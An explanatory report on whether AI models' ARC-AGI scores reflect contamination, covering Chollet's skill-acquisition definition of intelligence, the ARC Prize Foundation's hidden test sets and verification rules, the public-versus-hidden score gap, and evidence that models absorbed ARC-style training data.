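# François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation on whether ARC-AGI scores reflect contamination

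## How Chollet separates skill from the ability to acquire it

François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs it. The Foundation attributes AI models' scores on the first two versions partly to a real but limited ability to adapt to new problems and partly to training on large amounts of similar material, though it does not know how much the training adds.

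Knoop made the claim in ARC Prize's December 2025 results post (ARC Prize, 2025), and *ARC Prize 2025*, that year's technical report, repeated it (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The official scores come from puzzles that the Foundation has never published, and a model that solves unpublished puzzles would ordinarily get credit for generalizing. The Foundation withholds some of that credit for reasons that go back to the definition of intelligence in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the puzzles.

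### The puzzles

A task in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, typically has about three solved examples, called demonstration pairs, and usually one unsolved example. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see these values as colours, such as green for 3, while language models read the integers stored in the task files.

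In one task that Chollet prints, the input contains a stretch of diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line extends until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. No instruction mentions lines or bouncing, so the test-taker has to infer the rule from the example pairs. An answer gets credit only if every cell and the grid's height and width are correct. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test input. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that allow two. Each task follows a different rule, so solving one is not supposed to reveal the next.

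Chollet designed the tasks to require only Core Knowledge, a small set of concepts that, according to a theory in developmental psychology, all humans share from very early in life. These concepts include the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, counting and simple arithmetic with small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. He excluded words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what those mean. If every test-taker starts with the same few concepts, differences in their scores should reflect how well they work out new rules.

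### How to buy a score

In 2019, Chollet objected that AI researchers kept picking a game, building a system that beat the best humans at it, and treating the win as a step towards general intelligence. It is reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game, and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things. A machine can play well without those broader abilities. Its builders can write the knowledge in by hand, as with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, or they can supply so much practice that little remains to work out. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public got access to it, players well below champion level found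 reliable ways to beat it within days.

The same paper imagines an extreme case, a lookup table that stores situations from a game with the right move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move stored for the most similar old one. The table hardly generalizes, and adding entries does not change that, but with enough entries it would master any video game for which someone can generate unlimited data. Chollet says that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill, and a score alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

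Chollet argues that a test of the ability to acquire skills should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met. He calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalization. An engineer can study a published IQ test, spot the trick behind a type of question, and write a program that answers new questions of that type. The program has never encountered those questions, but the engineer worked out how to solve them. Chollet's condition excludes this case by counting the developer as part of the system. For a language model, the developers' contribution would include their choice of training data.

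### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill it gains for the knowledge and practice it was given. To make this exact, the paper borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard. Three quantities then describe how a system might arrive at such a solution:

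- **Priors** are the share of the solution's information that the system already contains before it begins training on the task.
- **Experience** is the information that training supplies, as a proportion of the solution. It counts only what is relevant to the solution and new to the system at that moment, so noise and needless repetition add nothing.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing once one has both the initial system and the simplest program that performed perfectly in training. If the behaviour that worked in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

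The formula, with some subscripts dropped, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left( \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right)$$

The most important part of the formula is the fraction, which divides generalization difficulty (GD) by priors plus experience (P + E), all the information the system was given about the task. C is a curriculum, a particular course of training that brings the system up to the required skill, and p is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the required skill only some of the time therefore gets a lower total. The threshold θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value that the measure's designer places on reaching it. The formula averages over all the tasks in the chosen scope, which for Chollet is the tasks that people can learn.

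Nobody can evaluate this for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary task. Chollet speaks only of someday using a computable approximation. An ARC-AGI-1 score is just the percentage of tasks solved. The benchmark is designed to keep priors and experience low and difficulty high, but the score measures none of the three, and Chollet lists the missing measure of difficulty among ARC's weaknesses. The Foundation still works from the same idea. ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and treats the number of moves a player needs in ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of experience.

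### Two systems with the same score

An invented example shows what the ratio adds. Systems A and B each solve 80% of a set of hidden ARC tasks, A after practising on 400 tasks and B after practising on a million similar computer-generated ones. To simplify the arithmetic, the example treats the whole benchmark as one task with a value of 1, sets the required skill at 0.8, and assumes that both systems always reach it. The values for priors, experience and difficulty are also made up.

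| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Practice tasks | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Multiplied by skill of 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

A's intelligence score is more than thirteen times B's, although the two tie on the benchmark. B did 2,500 times as much practice but has less than three times the experience, because most of the million lookalikes repeat what B had already learned. B's numerator is also smaller, because after such dense practice, a program that handles the training tasks needs little change to handle the hidden ones, and B therefore has to generalize less than A does. B's score would be the same if it had absorbed the lookalikes during its general training, before anyone gave it an ARC task. They would then count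 as priors instead of experience, and the formula adds the two together.

### Leaked tasks and absorbed knowledge

System B never saw a hidden task, so its case differs from task leakage, in which particular test tasks, or information about them, reach a system's developers or its training data. Leakage can be gradual. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants in four competitions had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks. The remedy for leakage is better secrecy and fresh tasks.

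The 2025 technical report introduces the term knowledge overfitting, which describes system B. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and then does badly on new ones, so a hidden test exposes the problem. In knowledge overfitting, the model does well on the hidden test. Chollet and colleagues say this happens when the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones and the model has trained on a large amount of material from that domain. The model must also be able to adapt a little to handle the differences between the tasks it trained on and the hidden ones. They count that ability as real progress and credit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with "non-zero fluid intelligence".

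*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could produce the effect without access to any hidden task. A model writes and solves new ARC-style puzzles, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this cycle can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the likely puzzles so densely that the model has little or nothing left to work out during the test. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or by design, and cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 as evidence.

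One of ARC's original design assumptions has failed. Chollet wanted a benchmark whose tasks nobody could generate at will, and thought ARC's handmade puzzles would meet that requirement. But by the end of 2024, according to that year's technical report, there was a public collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks, as well as Re-ARC, a program that produces endless new instances of the 400 public training tasks. In the 2019 paper, Chollet did warn that a set of only 1,000 tasks, some of them overlapping in concept, might be open to shortcuts.

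Secrecy keeps a test set's answers out of the training data, but it doesn't limit how much a system has learned about puzzles of the same kind. Chollet's definition of intelligence puts that learning in the denominator, so a high score on an unleaked test set is weaker evidence of intelligence than it seems.

A machine-learning engineer could fairly answer that the field has always used "generalization" to mean solving unseen examples. By that standard system B generalizes, and "overfitting" is the wrong word for it. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition. For someone who only needs ARC puzzles solved, A and B are equally good.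 The definition matters when people use the score to predict how a model will handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. ARC-AGI exists to support such predictions, and for that purpose B's 80% is much weaker evidence than A's.

### The objection from a human lifetime

Adults have spent decades looking at objects, counting things and noticing patterns before they try the puzzles, so it may seem unfair to count a million practice puzzles against a machine while ignoring that experience.

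Chollet's rules for comparing people with machines require both to face the same range of tasks, aim at the same level of skill and start from similar priors. The more intelligent one is then whichever needs less experience to reach that level. ARC tries to equalize the priors by restricting its tasks to Core Knowledge. Chollet's formula also counts only information relevant to the tasks, so twenty years of cooking and conversation add very little to a person's total experience, while nearly all the information in a set of ARC lookalikes counts.

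That is a good answer to the simple form of the objection, since growing up does not involve specific training in coloured-grid puzzles. It leaves two difficulties. The first is that some of what adults have learned probably does help, from jigsaws to video games to drawing on squared paper, and the benchmark does not measure how much. Whether Core Knowledge is innate is also unsettled. The 2019 paper treats it as innate but leaves its exact content an open question, whereas both technical reports describe children acquiring it, typically before the age of four.

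A second difficulty is that a model trained mostly on text may lack some of a child's grasp of objects and space. Chollet grants that a system with fewer priors than a human is at a disadvantage, and the public training tasks are partly meant to compensate by exposing test-takers to the Core Knowledge they will need. Some ARC-style training therefore only gives a model the priors humans already have, while the rest gives it an advantage over them. Chollet offers no way to separate the two, and concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical.

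The reply therefore supports ranking systems as far apart as A and B, but it does not show how many points to subtract from a published score. In the 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues maintain that knowledge overfitting helps models solve ARC tasks, but acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much.

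## Hidden test sets and verified scores

The Foundation guards against contamination mainly by keeping some of its puzzles unpublished. How well this works depends on who has handled those puzzles and how often the Foundation has reported scores on them.

### Who sees which tasks

Anyone can download the public tasks, which come as an easier training set and a harder evaluation set. The Foundation sends the semi-private tasks over the internet to AI companies' models. It keeps the private tasks for its prize competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants' programs run there without an internet connection.

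| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | at least 400 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | The Foundation and the companies whose models it tests |
| Private | 100 | 120 | The Foundation and a few trusted parties |

The 2025 report by Chollet and colleagues lists only 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, carried over from ARC-AGI-1. The 120 public evaluation tasks appear in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's results page for that Anthropic model. The training set probably has more than 400 tasks, because *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the new version, describes adding others that most human testers found easy.

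In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues said that only scores on the private set could be claimed as records. A year later they accepted semi-private scores too. Many leading models run only on their makers' servers and cannot enter an offline contest, so they could not have held a record under the old rule. The tasks are less secret under the new rule, because every test of such a model sends them to an outside company.

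### How a hidden set wears out

ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019, so entrants could learn about them from the roughly 10,000 scores they had received. If an entrant adds a routine for mirror-image patterns and the score rises from 30 to 32, the hidden set probably contains tasks about reflection, and the entrant can write more such routines. Information can also leak when entrants aren't trying to work out what the tasks are. Someone who submits fifty variants of a program and keeps the highest scorer has picked the variant that best fits those 100 tasks, which may not be the best at ARC puzzles in general.

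Many of the tasks were also too easy to solve with a crude method. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private set, but Chollet and colleagues found that the year's entries together solved 49%. Those teams all used brute-force program search, which can solve tasks even if they have been kept secret. A computer tries combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduces the demonstration pairs.

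In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, each entry ran on all 240 hidden tasks. Entrants saw their semi-private score after each submission, so they could tune a program against it. They could not do this with the private score, which decided the ranking, because it stayed hidden until the contest closed.

The designers also tried to make the sets equally hard. They tested candidate tasks on 407 people and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. They removed overlaps where a single program would probably have solved two tasks, and they favoured puzzles that resist brute force. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, icecuber, the program that won in 2020, scores 17% on the first version and 1.6% on the second. The designers treat scores below 5% on the second version as noise.

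This arrangement protects the private set better than the semi-private set. Teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, so entrants may have received more scores on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks in one season than earlier entrants did on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks in four competitions. The Foundation also uses these semi-private tasks to test companies' models. The companies do not see each entrant's trial and error, but the winners publish their code, and a later model could be trained on it.

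### The gap between public and hidden scores

A model that has memorized public tasks should do worse on hidden ones. In 2024 the Foundation opened a leaderboard for systems that use the internet and published their public and semi-private scores side by side. ARC Prize's launch post, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, gives the icecuber figures below, and the 2024 report gives the others.

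| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |

Chollet and colleagues said they would consider a score overfit if the two results differed by more than 10 points. The results for the entry from Ekin Akyürek's team differ by more than 15 points, but it is listed second in the report's table without a warning.

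Icecuber has the largest gap, but it is not a language model and cannot have absorbed answers from the web. Its author could have tuned it by hand on the public tasks, or the public tasks may be easier. When ARC Prize launched the leaderboard, it said it had found evidence of this but did not know the cause. It listed small sample sizes, contaminated models, solutions tuned to public examples and uneven difficulty as possible causes. The Foundation's current policy treats the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easier than the semi-private ones.

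The 10-point rule can flag a discrepancy between scores, but it cannot separate overfitting from unequal difficulty. If the public tasks were six points easier for a system like Akyürek's, the rest of its gap would fall within the limit. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' language models, noted that many models score much lower on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* took the drop as a sign of memorization. On ARC-AGI-1, at least part of such a drop would occur without memorization, because the public tasks are easier.

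Greenblatt's public score was a point lower than his semi-private one, though memorized answers and easier tasks should both have raised it. His system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. ARC Prize noted that many leading language models had trained on data from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the public answers are posted.

Chance may explain the difference between public and hidden scores. If a system that solves half of all ARC puzzles were tested on 400 public tasks and 100 hidden ones drawn at random from the same pool, its two scores would differ by more than 10 points about 7% of the time. Ten points is therefore a sensible allowance for sets of this size, and the gaps for Berman and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too small to support any conclusion about memorization.

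### The rules for a verified score

In November 2025 the Foundation launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme for certifying scores. Companies had been announcing their own ARC-AGI results, and the Foundation objected that differences in tasks and prompts made the numbers impossible to compare. To verify a score, the Foundation runs the test itself on hidden tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation's current testing policy requires every company to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise to keep no copy of the tasks. The Foundation leaves web search off because a search query could leak a hidden task. By default, models also cannot run code or use other tools, so they simply receive a puzzle and return a grid. The published score comes from a single run, which may cost at most $10,000. The Foundation concedes that some leakage is possible over time, and relies on new versions of the benchmark,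 roughly one a year, to limit the effect on scores.

A company that sells access to its models must also take in more than $10 million a month before the Foundation will test them. The Foundation's reason is that companies of this size face commercial pressure to make models that generalize, which should discourage them from overfitting to a benchmark. This is a plausible reason to exclude a small firm whose only product is a high ARC score, but a less convincing reason to trust a large one. Large companies also gain from a good score on launch day, and they can add millions of ARC-style puzzles to a model's training without making it worse at anything their customers pay for.

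The Foundation takes donations from AI companies, including five it named as supporters when it announced the verification programme. Under the policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what the Foundation tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models the Foundation tests, and must take no part in decisions about that company's results. An academic panel reviews the methods. Its members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They do not check individual results, so outsiders still have to trust the Foundation's report of any semi-private score.

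Outside developers can ask the Foundation to verify an open-source system. The policy limits the gap between such a system's public and semi-private scores to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closer in difficulty.

The three-point limit is very tight for sets of 120 tasks. If a system solves 90% of such puzzles in the long run, and both sets are random draws, the gap will exceed three points by chance in more than two comparisons out of five. Matching the sets for human difficulty probably lowers that figure, but by an unknown amount. The limit does not apply to companies' own models, but if it did, Claude Opus 5 would have failed at its highest reasoning setting and passed at a lower one. At the highest setting, it solved 114 of the 120 public tasks, or 95%, and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, a gap of 4.6 points. At the lower setting, it scored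 90.8% and 88.3%, a gap of 2.5 points.

### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, with a requirement to retain data from its use. The Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, which kept the model off the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

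ARC Prize later published scores. Its *Results* table, which has entries up to November 2026, lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Presumably Anthropic agreed to an exception, since the policy requires a zero-retention agreement from every company, but the table doesn't include the terms.

The Foundation was evidently willing to go without a prominent result to protect its tasks. That protection still depends on a company keeping its promise, because the tasks must be sent to the company's servers for the model to answer them.

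### What the gap cannot detect

The policy accepts an outside system when the gap between its public and semi-private scores is small. It also treats a gap that narrows over the years as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. A small gap is therefore reassuring in one place and worrying in another. Some simple algebra shows why both readings can be right. Let P be a model's public score and S its semi-private score, and suppose that separate effects simply add up:

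$$P = a + k + m + d \qquad\qquad S = a + k + l$$

Here a is what the model would score with no ARC-style training, and k is the boost from having absorbed many similar puzzles. The boost from memorized public tasks is m, the boost from leaked hidden tasks is l, and d is the amount by which the public set is easier. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$P - S = m + d - l$$

A large gap between public and hidden scores suggests memorized public answers (m) or an easier public set (d), so it makes sense to limit the gap. It also makes sense to watch for narrowing, because if hidden tasks begin to leak, l grows and the gap shrinks. But a single small gap is ambiguous, because a model that gained eight points from memorized public tasks and eight from leaked hidden ones would show the same gap as a model that gained nothing from either.

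A narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores has also become hard to interpret, because scores are close to the maximum. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a seven-point gap on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5, at its highest setting, missed 5 of the 400 public tasks and scored 97.5% on the semi-private set, a gap of just over one point. The smaller gap could be a sign of leakage, but two scores this close to 100% can't be far apart anyway. In ARC Prize's table, ten entries scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

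The boost from similar puzzles, k, raises both scores equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This boost is knowledge overfitting, which Chollet and colleagues believe is helping models on both versions. For example, a model with 70 points of untrained ability and a model with 40 points plus a 30-point boost would each score 70% on both sets. Replacing the hidden tasks with new ones of the same kind would remove l but not k.

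The fully private set has the same limitation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Their programs ran offline and were ranked on tasks that the Foundation does not send to AI companies. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore possible without leakage through a company's servers, which makes it less likely that leaked tasks are the main reason for the leading models' similar semi-private scores. The result does not determine k, because an offline program can still use everything it learned from ARC-style puzzles before the contest.

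## Signs that models have absorbed ARC-style data

The Foundation released the second version of the puzzles in March 2025. Two months later, *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper describing them, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

| Model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | April 2025 | 2.9% |
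| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Late 2025 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the exact figure for o3, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the one for Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's December 2025 results post gives the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

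A steep rise in ARC scores does not prove that models were specially prepared for the test, because they also improved on many other tests during those eighteen months. Practice on similar puzzles raises both public and hidden scores, so comparing the two cannot reveal it. Evidence has to come from what models write while they work or from what developers disclose about training.

### The claim and its wording

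In the results post, Knoop wrote "we believe this is happening" to both versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". A month later, Chollet and colleagues changed "believe" to "assert" and "incidentally" to "accidentally" in their technical report. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* went back to "believe" and added an explanation of how a developer could cause the effect.

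A company that gathers text from the web will unintentionally pick up ARC puzzles, solutions and discussions that people have posted. If it wants a better score, it can get more data by generating as many practice puzzles as it can pay for.

None of the three documents quantifies the effect. The April paper says practice could either reduce the need to adapt during the test or remove it entirely. If practice had removed it, a high score would contain no information about adaptation, but the Foundation does not claim this.

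All three documents quote the same line from one model's reasoning as evidence. Knoop and the April paper call it a "bit of evidence", which is a better description than the January report's claim that it "demonstrates this pattern".

### What Gemini 3 wrote

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using software that sends each puzzle as rows of integers. A row could be 3, 3, 6, 3, for example. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's display uses those colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt did not mention ARC or say that the numbers stood for colours.

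Coincidence is unlikely, because numbers have no natural colours and other conventions assign them differently. For example, in the standard code for coloured text on a computer terminal, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training and connected it with bare grids of integers. The trace supports the Foundation's conclusion that ARC data is "well represented" in the model.

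The colour words must have come originally from something people wrote about ARC, because computer-generated puzzles stored as integers contain none. People have been publishing ARC's colour code since 2019 in papers, tutorials and the code that draws the grids, and a model trained on the web could learn it from any of these. A model that already knew the words could then have repeated them in its own practice solutions. Their use therefore doesn't show that the model practised deliberately. It also doesn't show that any hidden task leaked, because public and hidden tasks use the same colours.

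Recognizing the format may also add very few points. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share a format and a colour code, and ARC Prize thought the released version of o3 had probably had "some indirect exposure" to the benchmark. That model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. If it had learned the colour code, that added almost nothing to its ARC-AGI-2 score. Absorbed data could explain the later rise in scores only if models had absorbed much more than the format, such as the kinds of rules in the puzzles.

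The trace also comes from only one model, and the Foundation has published no such evidence for any other, although its claim is about leading reasoning models in general. Knoop's post quotes reasoning from two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and QwQ 32B, but those passages refer to rows and columns without naming a colour. Knoop chose them to illustrate self-correction, so they don't show that the models were unfamiliar with ARC.

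### OpenAI's o3 and the public tasks

OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had trained a preview version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, reported that this version scored 75.7% on the benchmark's semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet added that the Foundation had not tested a version without the ARC training, so it did not know how much of the score the ARC data explained.

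The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53%, down from the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole 23-point drop to that. OpenAI also said that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and images, and that it could not use as much computation as the preview. Changing the amount of computation alone had moved the preview's score by almost 12 points. The released model also failed to return answers for 7 of the 100 tasks, which the Foundation marked as wrong.

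Critics objected to the training itself. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* put "cheated" in quotation marks and said that o3 had "trained on the test" instead of starting from scratch. This is inaccurate because OpenAI disclosed training on public training tasks, which ARC publishes for that purpose, and o3 was scored on hidden tasks. OpenAI staff replied to such criticism that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they had not tuned the finished model for the benchmark.

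Melanie Mitchell, who now sits on the Foundation's academic panel, made a better objection. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes her view that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" in the domain or on particular tasks. Her objection is about what the score means, and it leaves open whether OpenAI broke a rule. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the 300 tasks count as experience, so o3's result is less impressive than the same score from a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle. They are still a small amount of practice, since a person could work through 300 public puzzles in a few hours at about 30 seconds each, the average *ARC-AGI-3* reports for the first version.

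The rules allowed OpenAI's training, but the complaint about comparison is also fair, because a chart that puts o3 beside models without the same preparation doesn't compare them on equal terms.

### Changing the symbols

Mitchell also proposed testing what models had learned by giving them variants of particular tasks, or problems that use the same concepts outside ARC. The simplest variant would replace the integers with other symbols. If every 3 becomes a K and every 6 becomes a T, a rule about moving or reflecting shapes stays the same. The change should therefore lower the scores of models that rely on familiar-looking grids, but not of models that work out the rule from the examples.

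A drop in score could have a cause unrelated to earlier practice. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, study how the encoding of an ARC grid affects what a model perceives in it. Letters might be harder than digits for a model to line up into rows and columns. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping the digits and shuffling them, so that 3 replaces 6 and so on.

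An unchanged score would also be ambiguous, because developers of ARC solvers often multiply their training puzzles by shuffling the colours. A model trained this way would cope with a shuffled test even if it had trained on a million similar puzzles. The symbol test can detect dependence on ARC's surface appearance, but it can miss extensive knowledge of its rules. Mitchell's suggestion of using the same concepts in another domain addresses the Foundation's concern more directly, because practice with coloured grids would help less there.

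### Practising on invented puzzles

The deliberate route to dense knowledge is the training loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. A developer could carry it out as follows:

1. A model invents a rule, such as "drop every shape to the bottom of the grid, then recolour the largest", and writes a short program that applies it.
2. The developer runs the program on several random grids. The results supply the demonstration pairs and a test input with a known answer.
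3. The model tries to solve the puzzle many times without access to the program, and writes out its reasoning on each attempt.
4. A checker compares every answer with the correct grid, cell by cell, and throws away the failures.
5. The developer trains the model on the reasoning from the successful attempts. The improved model can solve harder puzzles, so the next round starts with harder rules.

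ARC suits this procedure because a computer can check the answers. The loop would be much harder to run on essays, because somebody would have to judge each attempt.

The LessWrong post on o3 argued that almost nobody writes out how they solve visual puzzles like ARC's, so language models could not have learned to do it from their training data. The loop removes that obstacle because the model writes the explanations itself and the checker keeps the ones that led to a correct answer.

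Without memorizing any puzzle, a model trained this way could learn to check for falling objects, then for symmetry, then for a shape that differs from the rest, and to combine those ideas when one of them fails. This would help it on hidden tasks built from the same concepts. ARC's restriction to Core Knowledge makes the test fair to people, but it also makes the test easier to prepare for, since a short list of permitted concepts leaves fewer kinds of rule to practise.

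Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the training puzzles contain every concept needed to solve the evaluation puzzles. This is close to the Foundation's condition for knowledge overfitting, which is that the public and hidden tasks come from much the same distribution.

The mechanism is plausible, but the Foundation has not shown that any particular company ran it on ARC. A model could learn some skills from the loop that apply only to coloured grids and others that are useful almost anywhere, such as checking a hypothesis against every example before answering. A developer who ran the loop might get a higher ARC score and a better general reasoner, but could not tell from the score how much of the improvement was specific to ARC.

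### Evidence from open systems

Competition entries are easier to study than companies' models because the winners publish their code. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. Its program relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and ran a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It also used test-time training, which adjusts the model again for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's examples.

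CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It has only 76,000 parameters, which start at random values for each puzzle. It searches for the most compact description of the puzzle's examples, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule, and uses that description to fill in the missing grid. One puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

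| System | Earlier practice on ARC-style puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | Public puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | None, but hand-written pattern-matchers | – | 13.3% |
| NVARC | Many synthetic puzzles | – | 24.0% |

CompressARC scored 20% on the first version's evaluation set, which shows that a system with no practice can solve some ARC puzzles. It scored 4% on the second version, below the 5% that ARC-AGI-2's designers treat as noise, so its results don't yet show that working from scratch achieves anything on the harder puzzles.

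In the table, neural networks with more practice score higher, as the Foundation's account predicts. But NVARC also has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as CompressARC and a different design, so the 20-point difference between them cannot be attributed to synthetic data. The scores also come from different task sets.

AlexNot doesn't fit the pattern. Case and Danger built it in 2026 without any neural network and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 each without training on similar tasks, though its pattern-matchers contain what Case and Danger knew about the domain. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's training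 had evidently not covered everything, because a simple search could still add solutions.

Yi-Chia Chen's winning score of 91.25% in 2026 ought to be the most informative case. Competing as Fields Model, Chen won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe Chen's training data. The score would fit the Foundation's account if Chen had used millions of synthetic puzzles, and would count against it if Chen had used few. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard. That beats the previous year's winning score, from NVARC, with about one-fiftieth of the parameters, so better methods probably account for part of the improvement, whatever the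 training data.

All the winning programs are open source, so a researcher could retrain Chen's system without synthetic puzzles, change nothing else, and measure how far the score falls. Only the companies that built GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 could run the same experiment on those models.

### Reasoning that depends on knowledge

The Foundation does not think absorbed data alone explains the scores. Its best evidence is the poor scores of models that answer without a reasoning stage. ARC's public puzzles and solutions had been online for about five years when Chollet reported that GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models of this type were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If training on ARC material from the web were enough, these models should have done much better.

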